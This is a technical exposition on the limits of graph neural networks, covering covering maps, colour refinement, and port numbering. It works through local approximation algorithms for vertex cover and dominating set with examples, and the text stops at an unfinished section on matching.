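A covering map can show that the nodes of two different graphs have the same views. *Universal covers, color refinement, and two-variable counting logic* (Krebs and Verbitsky, 2014) defines it as a map from the nodes of a graph H onto those of a graph G that preserves edges and matches the neighbours of each node one-to-one with the neighbours of its image. If the nodes have features or port numbers, the map must preserve these too. H is then called a lift, or cover, of G.

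For example, the six-cycle is a lift of the triangle. If we number the cycle's nodes from 0 to 5 and the triangle's from 0 to 2, we can map each node of the cycle to its remainder on division by 3. Node 4 maps to node 1, and its neighbours 3 and 5 map to 0 and 2, the neighbours of 1.

Neighbours match one-to-one at every step, so each walk from v in H corresponds to exactly one walk from v's image in G. The two nodes therefore have equal local views to every depth, and by the induction they have equal outputs. *Linear-in-Δ Lower Bounds in the LOCAL Model* (2013) treats this as the defining characteristic of anonymous models.

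Angluin concluded that an anonymous network cannot recognise a graph property if some graph G has the property and a lift of G lacks it. To recognise a property, all nodes must answer yes if the graph has it, and at least one must answer no if it does not. If every node of G answers yes, so does every node of the lift, which is wrong. *Lower Bounds for Local Approximation* (Göös, Hirvonen and Suomela, 2012) notes that planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing edges, can have lifts that are not planar, so no anonymous network can recognise planarity.

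A graph and its lift may still differ in their number of nodes. A readout that sums the vectors gives twice as much on the six-cycle as on the triangle. A readout that averages them gives the same result on both, because each kind of node makes up the same share of a graph and of its connected lifts.

### Colour refinement finds the same limit

Colour refinement, also known as the one-dimensional Weisfeiler–Leman test, is a quick check that can prove two graphs to be different. All nodes start with the same colour, or with one colour for each combination of features. In each round, the new colour of a node combines its old colour with those of its neighbours:

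Cₖ(v) = ( Cₖ₋₁(v), {{ Cₖ₋₁(u) : u ∈ N(v) }} )

The process ends when a round separates no more nodes. On the four-node graph, the first round separates the nodes by degree. The second changes nothing, because b and c each have one neighbour of degree 3 and one of degree 2. The final classes are {a}, {b, c} and {d}.

The formula is the general layer equation with functions that never map different inputs to the same output. A multiset network can therefore separate only what colour refinement separates. Sato credits this result to two 2019 papers, one by Xu and colleagues and one by Morris and colleagues. Xu and colleagues also introduced GIN, which reaches this limit. If degrees are bounded and features take finitely many values, a single setting of the weights lets an L-layer GIN with a readout separate every pair of graphs that colour refinement separates within L rounds.

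Krebs and Verbitsky prove that two nodes have the same colour after k rounds exactly when their local views agree to depth k. Their proof uses the universal cover, a tree that, unlike the local view, leaves out walks that immediately turn back. Cut at depth k, both trees distinguish the same nodes. Long before graph networks, Angluin had used colour refinement to decide whether two graphs have a common lift, which they do exactly when anonymous nodes cannot distinguish them.

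The Weisfeiler-Leman test compares how many nodes of each colour the two graphs have. *A Topological characterisation of Weisfeiler-Leman equivalence classes* (2022) points out that the test therefore separates any two finite graphs with different numbers of nodes, even when one is a lift of the other.

Colour refinement works very well on most graphs. Krebs and Verbitsky cite a theorem of Babai, Erdős and Selkow which implies that, for almost all graphs with n nodes, the process ends after at most two rounds. But "almost all" counts every possible graph equally, and in a typical one each node is joined to about half of the others. The theorem is therefore only weak evidence that colour refinement works well on molecules or other graphs of small degree, where symmetric structures such as rings are common.

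### The symmetric six-cycle

Colour refinement describes multiset networks. Port numbers can separate nodes that colour refinement cannot, such as b and c, but they do not always help. For example, suppose the nodes of a six-cycle are numbered clockwise from 0 to 5, and port 1 of each node leads to port 2 of the next. This port numbering is consistent because port 2 of each node leads back to port 1 of the previous node.

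All six nodes start with degree 2 and so with the same vector. Suppose they all have the same vector h after some layer. Each node then receives h and the number 2 at its port 1, and h and the number 1 at its port 2. In the next layer, all six nodes compute

f( h, h, 2, h, 1 )

and again have the same vector. They must all give the same output, however many layers the network has and whatever its weights are. This makes several standard problems impossible:

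- **Maximal independent set** (an independent set to which no node can be added). The set of all six nodes is not independent, and the empty set is not maximal.
- **Proper colouring.** All nodes receive the same colour, including neighbours.
- **Leader election** (selecting exactly one node). The network selects six nodes or none.

The edges look alike too, so the only matching the network can produce is the empty one, which rules out any finite approximation ratio for maximum matching.

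Göös and colleagues compare how different kinds of initial knowledge help an algorithm find a maximal independent set on a cycle of n nodes. With unique identifiers, the number of rounds needed is proportional to log* n, the number of times one must take the logarithm, starting from n, to get down to 1. If the algorithm can use only the order of the identifiers, the number of rounds needed is proportional to n. With port numbers and a direction on every edge, the task is impossible, because all the edges may point clockwise.

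The numbering works for cycles of any length, and each such cycle is a lift of a single node whose port 1 leads to its own port 2. *Linear-in-Δ Lower Bounds in the LOCAL Model* uses the term "factor graph" for the smallest graph that a given graph covers. Running the network on this one node gives the output of every node in a symmetric cycle.

Many other graphs have this kind of symmetry. Petersen showed in 1891 that if all nodes have the same even degree, the edges can be split into groups of cycles, where the cycles in each group together visit every node exactly once. All nodes look alike if, going round the cycles, port 1 of each node leads to port 2 of the next in the first group, port 3 leads to port 4 in the second, and so on. If all nodes have the same odd degree, the construction works whenever the graph has a perfect matching. The matching edges get the highest port number at both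 ends, and the remaining edges form a graph of even degree. Hella and colleagues proved that if such a graph has no perfect matching, every consistent numbering makes some nodes look different.

### Graphs that port numbers may fail to separate

A six-cycle has the same number of nodes and edges as two separate triangles. If port 1 of each node leads to port 2 of the next node around its cycle, every node in both graphs has the same local view, and even a readout over all nodes gives the same result for both graphs. The smallest vertex cover has three nodes in the six-cycle but four in the two triangles, so no port-numbered network can compute its size under this numbering. Such a network also cannot determine whether two colours are enough for a proper colouring, because they are enough only for the six-cycle.

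With other port numberings, a network can tell the two graphs apart in one layer. The ports of the six-cycle can be numbered so that its edges alternate between having port 1 at both ends and port 2 at both ends. Every port then leads to a port with the same number. No numbering of a triangle has this property, because the edges with port 1 at both ends would have to divide its three nodes into pairs. This numbering still leaves all six nodes of the cycle looking alike, however, so it does not help a network find a maximal independent set.

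Garg, Jegelka and Jaakkola (2020) established in *Generalization and Representational Limits of Graph Neural Networks* that CPNGNN, the port-numbered architecture of Sato and colleagues, separates the six-cycle from the two triangles under one consistent numbering but not under another. They developed a version of covering maps that includes port numbers, and used it to prove that such networks cannot in general compute several basic properties of a graph:

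- its girth (the length of its shortest cycle) and its circumference (the length of its longest)
- its diameter (the largest distance between two nodes) and its radius (the smallest distance within which some node can reach all the others)
- its number of cycles
- whether it contains k nodes that are all joined to one another.

The six-cycle and the two triangles demonstrate some of these limits. The shortest and longest cycles both have length 6 in the first graph and length 3 in the second. The first graph has one cycle and the second has two, and only the second has three nodes that are all joined to one another.

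For the diameter, we can use the carbon skeletons of decaprismane and dodecahedrane. Both have a perfect matching, and every node has degree 3, so we can number the ports so that port 1 always leads to port 2, and port 3 to port 3. All 40 nodes then have the same view. But decaprismane, which consists of two rings of ten atoms joined atom by atom, has diameter 6, while dodecahedrane has diameter 5. The radii are also 6 and 5, since every atom within a skeleton has the same position relative to the rest.

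### Picking a lucky numbering

A small change to the symmetric numbering of the six-cycle makes all the impossible problems solvable on that graph. Exchange the two port numbers of node 0 and leave the other nodes as they are. The nodes now receive these numbers from their neighbours:

| Node | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number received at port 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
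| Number received at port 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After one layer, nodes 0, 1 and 5 differ from each other and from the rest. After two, nodes 2, 3 and 4 also differ from each other, because 2 is next to 1, 4 is next to 5, and 3 is next to neither. A two-layer network can then elect node 0 as leader, or output the maximal independent set {0, 2, 4}.

Each node in the six-cycle can number its two edges in two ways, which gives 64 numberings, all of them consistent. In 36 of them, all six nodes have different views. In 24, the nodes form three pairs with the same view within each pair, and in the other 4, all six nodes have the same view. With a random numbering, a graph neural network with enough layers and suitable weights can therefore elect a leader more than half the time.

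In impossibility results for port-numbered networks, an algorithm has to succeed under every numbering, so one bad numbering in 64 is enough to make it fail. This is the right standard if someone else supplies the numbering. But the user of a graph neural network usually supplies it, and can therefore do better than the worst case. Garg and colleagues suggest trying several random numberings or learning a good one.

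The output then depends on the port numbering. If we swap the ports of node 3 instead of those of node 0, the same network elects node 3 as leader, although the graph is the same. This is harmless for a graph problem such as leader election, where any single leader is a valid solution. But it is a defect when there is only one correct answer, as when a network predicts a property of a molecule. The prediction could then change with the order in which a file lists the bonds.

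### Symmetry and distance

Adding layers does not help a network tell apart the nodes of a fully symmetric cycle. In other cases, a network gives two nodes the same output only because it has too few layers to reach the point where their surroundings differ. Take a symmetric cycle of 1,000 nodes and again exchange the ports of one node. After 10 layers, only the 21 nodes within ten steps of it have a different view from the others. The other 979 nodes all give the same output, so a proper colouring and a maximal independent set are both still impossible. With 499 layers, every node has a different view and both problems can be solved. But no fixed number of layers is enough for cycles of every length.

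The two obstacles need different proofs. Hirvonen and Suomela use covering maps to show that deterministic algorithms with port numbers cannot solve a problem at all. Unique identifiers remove this obstacle. To show that no algorithm can solve a problem quickly in any of the distributed models, even with unique identifiers, they compare what lies within a fixed distance of two nodes.

For any given graph, we can determine which obstacle applies. Krebs and Verbitsky cite a 1995 result of Norris that if two nodes of a connected n-node graph have equal views to depth n − 1, their views are equal to every depth. Two nodes that still look alike after n − 1 layers will therefore always look alike. With port numbers, far fewer layers may be enough. For a graph of diameter D, Hendrickx bounds the number by a constant times (D + D log(n/D)).

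Nodes in two different graphs can take longer to separate. Norris had asked whether n rounds are always enough for two graphs with at most n nodes each. Krebs and Verbitsky proved that they are not, by constructing pairs of graphs in which two nodes have equal views to depth 2n − 16√n but not to every depth. For n = 10,000, that is a depth of 18,400. A depth of 2n − 1 is always enough. The graphs in each pair are long chains that differ only at the far end from the two nodes. There, a step back towards the start in one graph can correspond to a step further away in the other. The mismatch shows up only after a walk to the far end and back, so the depth needed is close to 2n.

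## How can a graph network find a vertex cover at most twice the smallest?

On a symmetric cycle, all nodes give the same output, so the only vertex cover a graph network can produce contains every node. If the number of nodes is even, every second node is enough, which makes the network's cover exactly twice the smallest. A graph network whose nodes know only their degrees and port numbers therefore cannot guarantee a ratio below 2, however many layers it has. Göös and colleagues note that the same bound holds for constant-round algorithms even when nodes have unique identifiers.

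Showing that a network can achieve a ratio of 2 is harder. The usual centralised method finds a maximal matching and selects both endpoints of every matching edge. Anonymous nodes cannot do this, because they cannot find a maximal matching on a symmetric cycle. By 2008, local algorithms could guarantee a ratio of 2 + ε for any ε > 0, but nobody knew whether they could reach 2 itself. *A Local 2-approximation Algorithm for the Vertex Cover Problem* (Åstrand, Floréen and colleagues, 2009) proved that they can.

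### Edge packings

Their algorithm replaces the matching with an edge packing, which gives each edge e a weight y(e) ≥ 0 such that the total weight y[v] of the edges at any node v is at most 1. A node v is saturated if y[v] = 1, and an edge is saturated if at least one of its endpoints is. A packing is maximal if every edge is saturated, so that no weight can be raised without lowering another.

A maximal matching is a maximal edge packing in which every weight is 0 or 1. Edge packings can also use fractional weights, which remove the need to break symmetry. On a symmetric cycle, for example, giving every edge weight 1/2 saturates every node.

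The saturated nodes of a maximal edge packing form a vertex cover at most twice the size of the smallest one. They form a cover because every edge has a saturated endpoint. To bound its size, let C be the set of saturated nodes and C\* a smallest vertex cover. Then

|C| = Σ y[v] over v in C ≤ 2 Σ y(e) over all edges ≤ 2 Σ y[v] over v in C\* ≤ 2|C\*|

The equality holds because every node in C has total 1. The first inequality holds because an edge has two endpoints, so the sum over C includes each edge's weight at most twice. The second holds because C\* contains at least one endpoint of each edge, so the sum over C\* includes each edge's weight at least once. The last holds because no total exceeds 1.

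A centralised algorithm can find a maximal packing by taking the edges one at a time and raising each weight until an endpoint is saturated. In a graph network, all nodes act at once, and if the weights of all the edges at a node were raised independently, their sum could exceed 1.

### The algorithm with port numbers

For a worked example, extend the four-node graph (the triangle abc with d joined to a) by a tail, with e joined to c and f joined to e. The smallest vertex cover is {a, c, e}. No two nodes are enough, because the edges ad, bc and ef have no node in common. Number the ports as follows:

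| Node | Port 1 leads to | Port 2 leads to | Port 3 leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | d | c |
| b | c | a | |
| c | a | e | b |
| d | a | | |
| e | c | f | |
| f | e | | |

Each node plays two roles, sender and receiver, and can find one partner in each. In step j, every sender without a partner proposes through port j. Every receiver without a partner accepts one proposal, and if several arrive, it picks the one at the lowest-numbered port. Each step takes two rounds, one for the proposals and one for the replies. The two roles provide the asymmetry that anonymous nodes otherwise lack. Together, the nodes find a maximal matching in the bipartite double cover, a larger graph that contains a sender copy and a receiver copy of every node.

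In step 1, a proposes to b, b to c, c to a, d to a, e to c, and f to e. Node a receives d's proposal at port 2 and c's at port 3, so it accepts d's, which has the lower port number. Node c accepts e's proposal over b's for the same reason. Nodes b and e accept the only proposals they receive. In the remaining steps, b proposes to a, and c proposes to e and then to b, but these nodes have already accepted other proposals.

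| Node | Partner as sender | Partner as receiver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | d | 1 |
| b | none | a | 1/2 |
| c | none | e | 1/2 |
| d | a | none | 1/2 |
| e | c | f | 1 |
| f | e | none | 1/2 |

Each partnership adds 1/2 to the weight of its edge, so a node's total is half its number of partners. At this point edges ab, ad, ce and ef have weight 1/2, and ac and bc have weight 0.

*A Simple Local 3-Approximation Algorithm for Vertex Cover* (Polishchuk and Suomela, 2008) used this procedure earlier and obtained a ratio of 3. One can get this ratio by selecting every node that has at least one partner. These nodes cover every edge, because a sender without a partner has tried all its neighbours, so those neighbours must all have partners as receivers. No node has more than two partners, so the edges between partners form paths and cycles. The worst case is a path of three nodes, such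 as b–a–d, where the middle node alone would be enough. On the six-node graph, this rule selects all six nodes.

Åstrand and colleagues select only the nodes with total 1. Nodes with total 0 drop out, and the procedure runs again on the edges whose endpoints both have total 1/2. In the example, this leaves only the edge bc. Nodes b and c then propose to each other, both accept, and both join the cover. The final cover is {a, b, c, e}, which is 4/3 times the size of the smallest cover.

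The number of iterations does not depend on the size of the graph, because every node that remains after an iteration has lost at least one neighbour. If v has exactly one partner, u, and v is the sender in that partnership, then every neighbour of v must have a partner as a sender. Otherwise that neighbour would have proposed to v, and v, having no partner as a receiver, would have accepted. So u has a partner as a sender and also has v as its partner as a receiver, which gives u a total of 1 and removes it from the graph. The same argument works with the roles exchanged. The maximum degree therefore falls by at least one in each iteration, and no edges remain after Δ iterations.

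To obtain a single packing, halve the weights once more with each iteration:

y = y₀ + (1/2)·y₁ + (1/4)·y₂ + …

A node that reaches iteration k has used 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2ᵏ of its capacity, so 1/2ᵏ is left. The weights of iteration k, multiplied by 1/2ᵏ, fit into the remaining capacity and fill it at every node whose weights total 1 in that iteration. The packing is therefore valid and maximal. In the example, bc had weight 1 in the second iteration, so its final weight is 1/2.

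Iteration i, counting from 0, takes 2(Δ − i) rounds for the proposals and replies and one round in which neighbours exchange their totals. All the iterations together take Δ² + 2Δ rounds, one less than the paper's bound of (Δ + 1)². For Δ = 3, they take 7 + 5 + 3 = 15 rounds. Each message needs only two bits, because the nodes never calculate the final weights.

### The algorithm without port numbers

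A node in a multiset network cannot propose to one neighbour at a time. In *Fast Distributed Approximation Algorithms for Vertex Cover and Set Cover*, Åstrand and Suomela (2010) avoid proposals by having each node divide its remaining capacity equally among its unsaturated edges. Each edge then raises its weight by the smaller of the two shares it receives from its endpoints. The edge weights at a node can never total more than 1, because no edge's weight rises by more than the share from either endpoint.

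On the six-node graph, a and c each offer 1/3, b and e offer 1/2, and d and f offer 1:

| Edge | First offers | Increase | Second offers | Increase | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 1/3 and 1/2 | 1/3 | | | 1/3 |
| ac | 1/3 and 1/3 | 1/3 | | | 1/3 |
| ad | 1/3 and 1 | 1/3 | | | 1/3 |
| bc | 1/2 and 1/3 | 1/3 | | | 1/3 |
| ce | 1/3 and 1/2 | 1/3 | | | 1/3 |
| ef | 1/2 and 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 and 1/2 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

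After the first increase, a and c are saturated, and ef is the only unsaturated edge. Node e has a total of 5/6 and offers the remaining 1/6, while f offers 1/2. The second increase saturates e. The resulting cover, {a, c, e}, is the smallest possible.

Repeating these offers eventually produces a maximal packing, because each repetition saturates the node with the smallest offer in the whole graph, whose unsaturated edges all accept that offer. This argument guarantees only one newly saturated node per repetition, so it limits the number of repetitions only to the number of nodes. For a bound that depends only on Δ, Åstrand and Suomela also give the edges colours.

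All edges start with colour 1. Let D = 2(Δ − 1), the largest number of other edges that can share an endpoint with a given edge. The algorithm makes D + 1 passes. In each pass, the nodes go through the colours from 1 to D + 1, making offers only to unsaturated edges of the current colour. At the end of the pass, the remaining unsaturated edges may receive new colours.

Suppose an edge e is still unsaturated after its turn, and let s be the endpoint that made it the smaller offer. If every edge of that colour at s had increased by the full offer, s would be saturated, and so would e. Some other edge at s must therefore have increased by less than e. Let e point to an edge at s with the smallest increase. In the example, ef points to ce after the first increase, since ef rose by 1/2 and ce by 1/3.

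The increases get smaller along any chain of these pointers, so each edge already has a different increase from the edge it points to. The increases can therefore serve as colours. The number of possible increases is very large but depends only on Δ, and a technique Cole and Vishkin published in 1986 reduces it to three colours. Each edge writes its current colour in binary, compares it with the colour of the edge it points to, and keeps only the position and value of one bit in which they differ. Repeating this shortens the colours very quickly while keeping the two edges' colours different. The algorithm combines the result with the old colours and then reduces the total number of colours to D + 1 again. Edges that share an endpoint and already had different colours keep different colours.

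An unsaturated edge e starts with at most D rivals, which are other unsaturated edges that share an endpoint and a colour with it. Each pass that leaves e unsaturated removes at least one rival, because the edge that e points to is now either saturated or has a different colour from e. By the last pass e has no rivals, so both its endpoints offer it all their remaining capacity, and the smaller offer saturates the endpoint that made it.

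The colours and weights belong to edges, but a multiset network stores vectors only at nodes, and without port numbers a node cannot keep a separate record for each neighbour. In Åstrand and Suomela's solution, every node broadcasts its complete history in each round. The state of an edge depends only on the histories of its two endpoints, so a node can reconstruct the states of all its edges from its own history and those it receives. If two neighbours have the same history, the edges to them have the same weight and colour, and the node only needs to count them, which a multiset allows. The whole algorithm takes at most a constant times Δ² rounds.

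The same paper also gives a faster algorithm that uses port numbers and takes a number of rounds at most proportional to Δ. It first repeats the offers Δ times and uses each node's sequence of offers as its colour. Every edge still unsaturated then joins two nodes of different colours. The algorithm directs each of these edges towards the higher colour, uses the port numbers to divide them into Δ forests, and saturates the edges one forest at a time.

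### Why port numbers do not improve the ratio

Sato and colleagues prove that CPNGNN, the port-numbered architecture, can achieve a ratio of 2 for vertex cover and no better. Hella and colleagues point out that the algorithm without port numbers puts this approximation problem in MB(1), so a multiset network with degree features, such as GIN, can solve it too. The best worst-case ratio is therefore 2 with or without port numbers.

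Port numbers can still help on individual graphs. On the four-node graph, where no multiset network can find a smallest cover, the algorithm of Åstrand and colleagues finds one if b and c are at ports 1 and 2 of a, and a is at port 1 of both. On the six-node graph, the cover found using port numbers was larger, with four nodes instead of three.

The packings also differ. The Frucht graph has 12 nodes, all of degree 3, and no symmetry, meaning that its nodes can't be rearranged without changing its edges. A multiset network still gives all 12 nodes the same vector, because their local views are the same. As Åstrand and Suomela note, any algorithm without port numbers that finds a maximal packing must assign 1/3 to every edge of this graph. The 2009 algorithm never assigns 1/3 to an edge, because it builds its weights from halves, quarters and so on.

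### Layers, width and precision

Since each round becomes a layer, the algorithms need networks of the following depths:

| Algorithm | Port numbers | Ratio | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polishchuk and Suomela | yes | 3 | at most proportional to Δ |
| Åstrand and colleagues | yes | 2 | Δ² + 2Δ |
| Åstrand and Suomela, first algorithm | yes | 2 | at most proportional to Δ |
| Åstrand and Suomela, second algorithm | no | 2 | at most proportional to Δ² |

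For molecules, where Δ = 4, the formula in the second row gives 24 layers. Finding the exact minimum depth as Δ grows is a separate problem.

The 2009 algorithm needs only narrow vectors. The messages for a node's Δ ports take 2Δ bits. The state takes Δ bits to record which neighbours are still taking part, and about four more for the node's partners and its decision. The vector therefore has roughly 3Δ + 4 entries, or 13 for Δ = 3. Each entry is 0 or 1, so low numerical precision is enough. However, each layer has to apply several logical rules, so it needs a small perceptron instead of the single matrix in a CPNGNN layer.

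The algorithm without port numbers is far more demanding. For Δ = 3, it makes 5 passes through 5 colours, and each of the 25 turns takes five rounds of messages as the paper describes it, so the network would need more than a hundred layers, even though two increases were enough on the six-node graph. Complete histories also grow with each round, but they stay within a bound that depends on Δ.

If the network stores the weights as ordinary numbers instead, it may have to round them. Each turn can divide a node's capacity into up to Δ parts, so after 25 turns with Δ = 3, the guaranteed common denominator is 6²⁵, or about 2.8 × 10¹⁹. The usual 64-bit format represents whole numbers exactly only up to about 9 × 10¹⁵. Rounding has little effect on the size of the cover. If a node counts as saturated once its total reaches 1 − ε, the duality proof still gives a ratio of 2/(1 − ε), which is about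 2.02 for ε = 0.01. The recolouring step is more sensitive to rounding because it depends on whether two numbers are exactly equal.

Accepting a slightly worse ratio can also reduce the number of layers needed. A deterministic algorithm by Even, Ghaffari and Medina achieves a ratio of 2(1 + ε) for vertex cover in anonymous networks. It runs in a number of rounds at most proportional to log Δ / (ε log log Δ), and its messages have length at most proportional to (log Δ)/ε.

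### Nodes with different costs

When each node v has a weight w(v), the aim can be to find the cover with the smallest total weight. An edge packing can then have a total of up to w(v) on the edges at each node v, and the duality proof still works. Åstrand and Suomela's algorithms handle whole-number weights from 1 to W, and the number of rounds grows with W only as fast as log\* W.

Åstrand and colleagues prove that with unlimited costs, no constant-round algorithm can find a maximal packing, even on cycles. Suppose that all nodes along a stretch of the cycle are saturated. The weights of each node's two edges add up to the node's cost, so one weight is the cost minus the other. The weight of the last edge is then an alternating sum of all the costs along the stretch and the weight of the first edge. Changing one cost in the middle must therefore change the weight at one end or both, even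 if both ends are too far away for the information to arrive in time. The rest of the proof constructs costs and identifiers for which any constant-round algorithm would have to saturate such a stretch.

This shows why a graph network's node features may take only finitely many values. If costs can be arbitrarily large, no fixed number of layers is enough to find a maximal packing on every cycle. Other methods may still find a cover that costs at most twice the minimum, and Åstrand and colleagues give a local algorithm that does so for Δ = 3.

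### Set networks cannot achieve a ratio of 2

A set network cannot count equal messages, which worsens its guarantee for vertex cover. An example is a graph with three hubs, all joined to one another, and three stars, each with a centre and three leaves. Every leaf is joined to all three hubs, and each centre is joined to a different hub. The leaves and centres have degree 4. Each hub is joined to the two other hubs, nine leaves and one centre, so its degree is 12.

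Every node in this graph has neighbours of degree 4 and neighbours of degree 12. A set network therefore gives the same vector to all 12 nodes of degree 4, and the same vector to all three hubs, after any number of layers. Some edges join two hubs, so the network has to select all the hubs. Other edges join a centre to a leaf, so it also has to select all the nodes of degree 4. It selects all 15 nodes, although the three hubs and three centres are enough, so the ratio is at least 15/6 = 2.5.

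The example generalises to b − 1 hubs and b − 1 stars with b − 1 leaves each, joined in the same way. The maximum degree is b² − b, and a set network has to select all (b − 1)(b + 1) nodes, although 2(b − 1) are enough. The ratio is at least (b + 1)/2, which is more than √Δ/2, so no constant ratio is possible for all Δ.

However, set networks can guarantee a ratio of 1 + 2√Δ with a single layer. A node joins the cover if at least one of its neighbours has a degree no greater than its own, so every edge has at least one endpoint in the cover. To bound the size of this cover, let C\* be a smallest vertex cover. Any selected node outside C\* has all its neighbours in C\*.

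- **Degree above √Δ.** Each of these nodes has more than √Δ edges into C\*. At most Δ|C\*| edges lead out of C\*, so there are at most √Δ·|C\*| such nodes.
- **Degree at most √Δ.** Each of these nodes has a neighbour in C\* whose degree is also at most √Δ. Each such neighbour can account for at most √Δ nodes, so again there are at most √Δ·|C\*|.

The best ratio that set networks can achieve is therefore between √Δ/2 and 1 + 2√Δ for the values of Δ in the construction. Vertex cover with ratio 2 is a natural problem that separates SB from MB, unlike the artificial problems in Hella and colleagues' proofs.

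### Centralised algorithms and the Unique Games Conjecture

A ratio of 2 is also a barrier for centralised algorithms, but for a different reason. In 2009, Åstrand and colleagues described the best polynomial-time ratio for vertex cover as a long-standing open question. The main evidence that 2 is the limit came from Subhash Khot and Oded Regev, who had shown that it follows from the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each variable gets a label, and each constraint links two variables so that the label of one determines the label of the other. Under the conjecture, if enough labels are available, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which almost all constraints can hold at once from those in which almost none can.

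The conjecture is now a theorem. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that OpenAI released a proof on 6 October 2026, with a certificate for the proof checker Lean. Approximating vertex cover within a factor of 2 − ε is therefore NP-hard for any fixed ε > 0, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it unless P = NP.

The limit for anonymous networks comes from missing information rather than running time, so it does not depend on P ≠ NP or any other unproved assumption. A centralised algorithm can easily solve the problem on a cycle by walking around it and selecting every second node.

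The difference is even clearer on graphs of bounded degree, where centralised algorithms can guarantee a ratio below 2. When the maximum degree Δ is at least 3, linear programming reduces the problem to a set of nodes, at least half of which must be in any vertex cover. A polynomial-time algorithm can then properly colour these nodes with Δ colours, except in components where all nodes are joined to one another, which are easy to solve separately. Leaving out the largest colour class removes at least 1/Δ of the nodes, and the rest still form a cover. The ratio is therefore at most 2 − 2/Δ, or 4/3 for Δ = 3. This is consistent with the new hardness result, which concerns graphs of unlimited degree, because 2 − 2/Δ approaches 2 as Δ grows.

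Sato and colleagues conclude that a ratio below 2 requires a different kind of model or a graph network combined with another method, such as search. Such a combination can achieve this in polynomial time on graphs of bounded degree, but when the degree is unlimited, it cannot guarantee any fixed ratio below 2 in polynomial time unless P = NP.

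## What ratios are possible for dominating set, matching and independent set?

Graph neural networks can guarantee a ratio of 2 for vertex cover. Their guarantees for other problems range from equally good to none, depending largely on whether the problem asks for a small set or a large one. When all nodes look alike, a network selects either all of them or none. Selecting every node is always valid in a covering problem, such as dominating set, so the ratio is finite. In a packing problem, such as independent set, that selection isn't valid, so the network has to return the empty set.

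In two more covering problems, the solution is a set of edges. An edge cover touches every node. In an edge dominating set, every edge outside the set shares an endpoint with one inside it. The table below gives the best ratios that a fixed number of layers can guarantee for each Δ ≥ 2. The results come from Sato and colleagues, Göös and colleagues, *Local algorithms in (weakly) coloured graphs* (Åstrand, Polishchuk and colleagues, 2010) and *Distributed Algorithms for Edge Dominating Sets* (Suomela, 2010).

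| Problem | Port numbers only | Port numbers and edge directions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum dominating set | Δ + 1 | Δ + 1 for even Δ, Δ for odd Δ | Sato and colleagues; Åstrand and colleagues |
| Minimum edge cover | 2 | 2 | Göös and colleagues |
| Minimum edge dominating set | 4 − 2/Δ for even Δ, 4 − 2/(Δ − 1) for odd Δ | the same | Suomela; Göös and colleagues |
| Maximum matching | none | none | Sato and colleagues; Göös and colleagues |
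| Maximum independent set | none | none | Göös and colleagues |

Multiset networks, which use only node degrees, achieve the same ratios as port-numbered networks for dominating set and independent set. In edge problems such as matching, a node needs port numbers to pick out one of its edges.

### Selecting every node

A node dominates only itself and its neighbours, which is at most Δ + 1 nodes. Any dominating set of an n-node graph therefore has at least n/(Δ + 1) nodes, so selecting all n nodes gives a ratio of at most Δ + 1 and requires no layers.

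Sato and colleagues proved that port-numbered networks cannot guarantee anything better. For Δ = 3, the proof needs only the complete graph on four nodes, in which every node is a neighbour of every other. Number its ports as follows:

| Node | Port 1 leads to | Port 2 leads to | Port 3 leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | q | r | s |
| q | p | s | r |
| r | s | p | q |
| s | r | q | p |

Every port leads to a port with the same number, so all nodes receive the same inputs in every layer and must give the same output, as on the symmetric six-cycle. The empty set does not dominate the graph, so the network selects all four nodes, although any one would be enough. The ratio is 4, which is Δ + 1.

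The same proof works for every Δ, using the complete graph on Δ + 1 nodes. If Δ is odd, the edges split into Δ perfect matchings, and Åstrand and colleagues give each matching its own port number, as in the table. If Δ is even, numbering the ports along groups of cycles makes all nodes look alike. This numbering works on any graph whose nodes all have the same even degree. Lecture notes from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics show a symmetric network of this kind with eight nodes of degree 7, and conclude that an algorithm with port numbers cannot always find a dominating set that leaves out even one node.

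The bound also holds on large graphs. Consider first the graph formed by the corners and edges of a cube. If port 1 always runs along the length, port 2 along the width and port 3 along the height, all eight corners look alike, so the network selects all of them. Two opposite corners are enough to dominate the cube, so the ratio is again 4. This is because the cube is a lift of the complete graph on four nodes, with opposite corners mapped to the same node. The complete graph has arbitrarily large connected lifts, and in every lift the nodes that map to p make up exactly a quarter of the total and dominate all the others.

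### Directed edges and odd degrees

Göös and colleagues give the best ratio for dominating set as 2⌊Δ/2⌋ + 1, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. This equals Δ + 1 when Δ is even and Δ when Δ is odd. Their result does not contradict the proof above, because in their model every edge also has a direction that both endpoints know.

On the complete graph with four nodes, edge directions always break the symmetry. Each of the six edges leaves exactly one node, so the nodes have one and a half outgoing edges on average. Some nodes must therefore have at least two and others at most one. A network can select the nodes with at least two, and there are at most three of these. Any single node dominates the graph, so the ratio is at most 3, which is Δ.

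When degrees are even, directions may not help. On the complete graph with five nodes, we can direct the edges around the same cycles that we used to number the ports. Every node then has two outgoing and two incoming edges, always at the same port numbers, so the network has to select all five nodes. For molecules, where Δ = 4, the best ratio is therefore 5 with or without directions. The same example shows why the ratio cannot be below Δ when Δ is odd. For example, the graphs of maximum degree at most 5 include this graph, where the ratio is 5.

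A graph of odd maximum degree can also contain nodes of even degree. To handle these, Åstrand and colleagues use the edge directions and an algorithm of Naor and Stockmeyer to find a weak 2-colouring of the odd-degree nodes and their neighbours. They then dominate this coloured part with at most half of its nodes, and add all the other nodes to the dominating set. If the coloured part has m nodes and c nodes lie outside it, the dominating set has at most m/2 + c nodes.

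The c outside nodes and all their neighbours have even degree, so their degree is at most Δ − 1. A node that dominates any of the c nodes therefore dominates at most Δ nodes, including itself, so every dominating set has at least m/(Δ + 1) + c/Δ nodes. The ratio to this bound is (Δ + 1)/2 on the coloured part and Δ on the rest, so the approximation ratio is at most Δ overall.

A graph network could use the same algorithm if each port came with one extra bit giving the edge's direction. The user could set this bit by pointing every edge towards the endpoint that comes later in the file. The gain is small, though, because for Δ = 3 the guaranteed ratio only improves from 4 to 3.

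### How a network selects a matching

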